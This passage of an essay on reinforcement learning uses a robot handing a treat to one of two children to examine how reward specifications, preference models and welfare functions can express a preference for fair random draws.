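A rater could compare a robot that always gives Ben the treat with one that gives it to each child half the time. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much such comparisons can add. They compared 17 ways of stating an objective by which rankings of policies each can produce.

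One way to rank probability distributions over trajectories is to give every trajectory a score and average the scores. Another is to assign a value directly to the whole distribution. Some rankings provably require the second method. For example, someone may want a trajectory to have a probability of at least one half but not care how far above one half it is. No trajectory scores can express this, because a score high enough to encourage the trajectory also rewards making it more likely than necessary. The mother's preferences are another example, since her formula V is highest when Ben's chance is 5/8.

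Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that a ranking of distributions over finitely many trajectories must violate continuity or independence if no scores can express it. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder whether the more general methods are worth having. The mother's preference is a good reason to think they are, because it violates independence and still seems sensible.

Ordinary training needs only a small change to represent her ranking. One of the 17 methods, regularised reinforcement learning, subtracts a penalty that depends on the probabilities of the policy's actions. If the rewards are 10 for giving the treat to Ben and 8 for giving it to Abbie, and the penalty is −8p(1−p), the result is exactly V. Because this penalty is negative, it acts as a bonus for randomness. Unlike an entropy bonus, it need not reward random variation in wording or napkins. But it rewards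 only randomness in the robot's own actions, so a robot that tosses a real coin and acts on the result gets no bonus, because its action is certain once the coin has landed.

More general methods are harder to use. One of them, in its most expressive form, may need a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 functions for only ten states and four actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods in general.

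Raters would also need more evidence. In a hundred films, a fair robot would give Ben between 40 and 60 treats about 96% of the time, but a robot that gives him a 55% chance would do so about 86% of the time. Engineers could instead tell raters the probabilities, if the raters trust them and understand what the numbers mean.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) starts from preferences between distributions over trajectories, without assuming a reward. It proves that if the preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy independence in the form used here, some deterministic policy is optimal. An agent can find this policy by working backwards from the last step, even if continuity fails. So dropping continuity alone never makes a random policy strictly better than every deterministic one.

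Without independence, there may be no optimal policy in their sense, meaning one that is best from every point the agent might reach. In their example, an action is bad while the agent might still see either of two signals, but good once it has seen a particular one. The best plan at the start is never to take the action, but that plan is no longer best after that signal, when taking the action is better.

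The impartial mother has a similar problem, because a robot that looks only at what can still happen would toss the coin again. Here, the robot can satisfy both the original plan and the later comparison by ignoring the coin and choosing a child at random, with equal odds, just before it hands over the treat. In other cases, engineers would have to judge policies only from the start, as Machina recommends, and could no longer rely on working backwards.

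### Expectation before or after welfare

Engineers can also give each child a separate reward and combine the rewards with a welfare function. Let G_A and G_B be Abbie's and Ben's returns, meaning their total rewards in an episode, and let W be the welfare function. The engineers can calculate either

expected W(G_A, G_B) or W(expected G_A, expected G_B)

The first formula measures how fair each result is and then averages those values, so it can express ex post fairness. The second averages each child's return and then measures how fair the averages are, so it can express ex ante fairness.

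Suppose a treat is worth 1 to the child who gets it, and W is the smaller of the two returns. In the last row of the table, a coin decides whether both children get a treat or neither does.

| What the robot does | Expected minimum | Minimum of expected returns | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the treat to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin between the children | 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| Tosses a coin for both or neither | ½ | ½ | ½ |

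Only the last column gives the ranking that Fleurbaey finds intuitive. It works like Saito's rule with equal weight on the two kinds of fairness, except that Saito uses a different welfare function.

Under the mother's formula, 10G_B + 8G_A + 8G_A G_B, the value of a toss also depends on when we take the expectation. If we apply the formula to the expected returns, the toss is worth 5 + 4 + 2 = 11. If we apply it to each episode and then average, the toss is worth 9, because only one child gets the treat and the last term is always zero. Subramani and colleagues prove that methods that take the expectation last can express only rankings that trajectory scores can express. Alamdari and colleagues also take it last, so their method doesn't reward a toss for its own sake.

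The order matters less when there are many treats. If a robot tosses a coin for each of 100 treats, each child's expected return is 50, and the child who gets fewer receives about 46 on average. For a single treat, these numbers are ½ and 0.

An engineer can train the robot on welfare after expectation by changing the rewards as the policy changes. Under the mother's formula, the reward for choosing a child is the value of a small increase in that child's chance, which is 10 + 8(1−p) for Ben and 8 + 8p for Abbie. If the robot always chooses Ben (p = 1), the rewards are 10 for Ben and 16 for Abbie, so training moves it towards Abbie. At p = 5/8 both rewards are 13, and training no longer moves it towards either child.

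The welfare function is hard to find. Engineers can learn from films of single episodes how much raters care about unequal results, but every film of the treat has one winner and one loser, whether or not their chances were equal. To learn how much raters value equal chances, engineers would have to ask about policies or visible draws.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

Training from human comparisons usually assumes that raters compare the total reward in two short clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that raters instead compare how good the decisions were. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because the crash happens after it ends, but most people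 would prefer the second.

They define the regret of an action as

regret = V\* − Q\*

where V\* is the highest expected reward available in the situation and Q\* is the highest expected reward still available once the agent has taken the action. They add up the regret over a film's steps and assume that

P(film 1 over film 2) = σ(regret of film 2 − regret of film 1)

An optimal action has no regret even if it turns out badly. The table applies this to the treat example, using rewards that already include the mother's fairness bonus.

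| Film | Reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to Abbie | 8 | 3 |
| Direct gift to Ben | 10 | 1 |
| Fair toss, Abbie wins | 10 | 0 |
| Fair toss, Ben wins | 12 | 0 |

A rater who compares rewards picks the toss over a direct gift to Ben 50% of the time if Abbie wins and 88% of the time if Ben wins. A rater who compares regret picks the toss 73% of the time whoever wins, because the decision to toss was equally good.

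This can make it easier to learn that tossing is best. Suppose the rater never wavers and the fairness bonus is only 1.5, so that the two results of the toss are worth 9.5 and 11.5. If she compares rewards, her answers reveal only the order 11.5, 10, 9.5, 8. Scores of 10.2, 10, 9 and 8 would fit equally well but would make the toss worth 9.6, less than a direct gift to Ben. If she compares regret, she always prefers a film of the toss, and the engineers learn that it is the better decision. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. Comparisons of total reward may fail to do so, for example when the rater never wavers.

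Knox and colleagues also found that regret predicted real people's comparisons better than total reward did. Policies trained on rewards learned from these comparisons using regret also tended to perform better on the task's true reward. But chance played no part in the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether raters ignore luck. They expect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on how the people are trained and how the question is asked.

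*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if raters judge by regret but engineers treat the learned scores as ordinary rewards. If the scores are exact, the best policy stays the same, because optimal actions score 0 and all others score less, but errors in the scores could still matter.

Both versions keep expected utility. The toss has no regret here only because we had already included fairness in the rewards. If the rewards were 10 and 8 for the results alone, tossing would be worth 9 and have a regret of 1. This regret also differs from Bell's, which depends on what the other option would actually have produced. Knox and colleagues compare an action with the best available action, whereas Ben's chance depends on what the same action would have led to if the coin had landed differently.

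### Priorities, limits and winners

Someone who refuses to trade safety for anything else violates continuity, because she won't accept even a small chance of disaster. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that lists of utilities can represent preferences that satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. A person compares options by the expected value of the first entry and uses later entries only to break ties. In the simplest safety case, the first entry reflects the probability of avoiding disaster and the second is ordinary utility.

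This doesn't account for the mother's preference for the toss, which contradicts independence. The theory keeps independence, and the proof of the contradiction doesn't use continuity. We could record the toss and make fairness the first entry, but the robot would then accept any loss for a slightly higher chance of a fair draw. For example, it would toss for a crumb rather than a whole treat if the crumb made a fair draw even 0.1 percentage points more likely. The mother, however, would give up the toss if a direct gift to Ben improved by more than 1.

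Engineers could do better by maximising expected reward on the condition that each child has at least a 3/8 chance. With rewards of 10 and 8, the robot would give Ben a chance of 5/8, as the mother wants. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that constrained problems like this violate both continuity and independence, and that the best policy may have to be random. Independence fails here because a coin toss between the two direct gifts satisfies the constraint, although each gift alone breaks it. The best policy may also change with the probabilities of the starting situations. And someone has to choose the limit of 3/8, which the mother's comparisons of single results don't reveal.

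Another approach is to find a policy that wins comparisons, without giving every result a score. Suppose most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single option beats both of the others, but there is always a random mixture that wins at least half the time against any alternative. Miroslav Dudík and colleagues named this mixture the von Neumann winner in 2015. It needs no reward function, so it can exist even when preferences aren't transitive.

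The mixture has nothing to do with fairness, though. If the mother picks a direct gift to Ben over one to Abbie 88% of the time, the winning policy always chooses Ben. If she is impartial, every mixture is a winner, and so is always choosing Ben. The method assumes that a random policy's chance of winning is the average of its possible results' chances, so a mixture can't beat both of those results.

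*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) applies this assumption only to individual criteria. Raters say which of two policies is better on each criterion, and engineers choose a target set of acceptable scores. The Blackwell winner is the mixture of policies whose worst comparison comes closest to that set.

For the treat, the two criteria could be what is better for Abbie and what is better for Ben. Suppose that when two robots make the same choice they tie, and each wins a tie half the time. A robot that chooses Ben with probability p then wins on Ben's criterion with probability p/2 against a robot that always chooses Ben. It wins on Abbie's criterion with probability (1−p)/2 against a robot that always chooses Abbie. These are its worst scores on the two criteria, and the lower of them is highest when p = ½. If the target is to score at least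 ½ on both criteria, an even draw comes closest. This is right for an impartial mother, but it depends on the target the engineers choose, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open how to choose a target automatically.

A test of the method used simulated self-driving cars. Fifty people compared five driving policies, and 41 people then compared two mixtures with the original policies. About 66% preferred one mixture to the policy that had won the overall comparisons, but 71% preferred that policy to the other mixture. The p-value for the first mixture's win was 0.03, which is weak evidence because only one of the two mixtures beat the earlier winner.

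It is also weak evidence that people value chances. The cars drew a new policy every 18 steps, and most of the test drives lasted 80 steps, so a passenger could experience several styles in one drive. A passenger can enjoy a mixture of comfort and speed because they get some of both. The mother's toss is different because only one child gets the treat.

### Asking about news and about other runs

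Jeffrey's approach suggests a different question for raters. Suppose engineers collect four films from different families, one showing a direct gift to a child in Abbie's position and three showing direct gifts to a child in Ben's. They ask the rater whether she would rather learn that one of these films shows what happened in a particular family, or that the children in that family got half each. Every film shows a direct gift, and only the rater is unsure which gift took place in that family, so the question involves no impossible lottery.

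If she cares about these children as the mother does about hers, she is indifferent, as the mother was about the grandmother's gifts. The engineers can then place halving at 0.75 without relying on how often she wavers. They have to explain the question carefully, since she might otherwise treat the four films as one robot's record and object that the robot favoured Ben. She also has to believe each film is equally likely to be the right one, which the engineers could check by asking how confident she is.

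These questions measure how much she wants each result, but a robot trained on the scores would still get no credit for an even draw inside its policy. Engineers could solve this by including the policy in the news. "Ben got the treat from a robot that gives each child an even chance" would then be worth 12, even if the film shows only a robot handing him the treat. The reward becomes r(τ, π), which depends on the trajectory τ and the policy π, and the expected reward is

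J(π) = Σ P(τ) r(τ, π)

The value of each policy, J, is still the average value of the ways things could go, as in Jeffrey's theory. But J no longer has to be linear in the policy's probabilities, because changing them also changes the rewards. J can therefore represent a ranking of whole policies that violates independence for plain outcomes.

Bradley and Stefánsson's theory suggests a way to calculate such a reward. For software, or a robot in a simulator, engineers can run the same situation again with fresh random draws and see who would have got the treat. If Ben's chance is p, two independent runs favour different children with probability 2p(1−p). Engineers could score the first run at 10 if Ben gets the treat and 8 if Abbie does, and add 4 whenever the second run favours the other child. The expected score is

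10p + 8(1−p) + 4 × 2p(1−p)

which is exactly the mother's formula V. A fair toss and an even draw inside the policy both score 11, while a robot that throws the coin so that Ben always wins scores only 10. A bent coin that gives Abbie a 1% chance earns almost no bonus. (During training, the policy affects both runs, so the engineers must give both credit for the bonus. If they credited only the first, the robot would settle on a three-quarters chance for Ben instead of 5/8.)

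The engineers can't learn the extra 4 from comparisons of direct gifts, so they have to ask at least one question about a fair draw, such as how much better a direct gift to Ben would have to be to match it. They also have to decide which differences between runs matter. Otherwise, a language model could earn the bonus by rewording the same answer. The two runs must also start from the same situation. If the robot gave the treat to whichever child stood closer, and the simulator moved the children between runs, the robot would look fair even though the children's positions decided who got the treat in each run.
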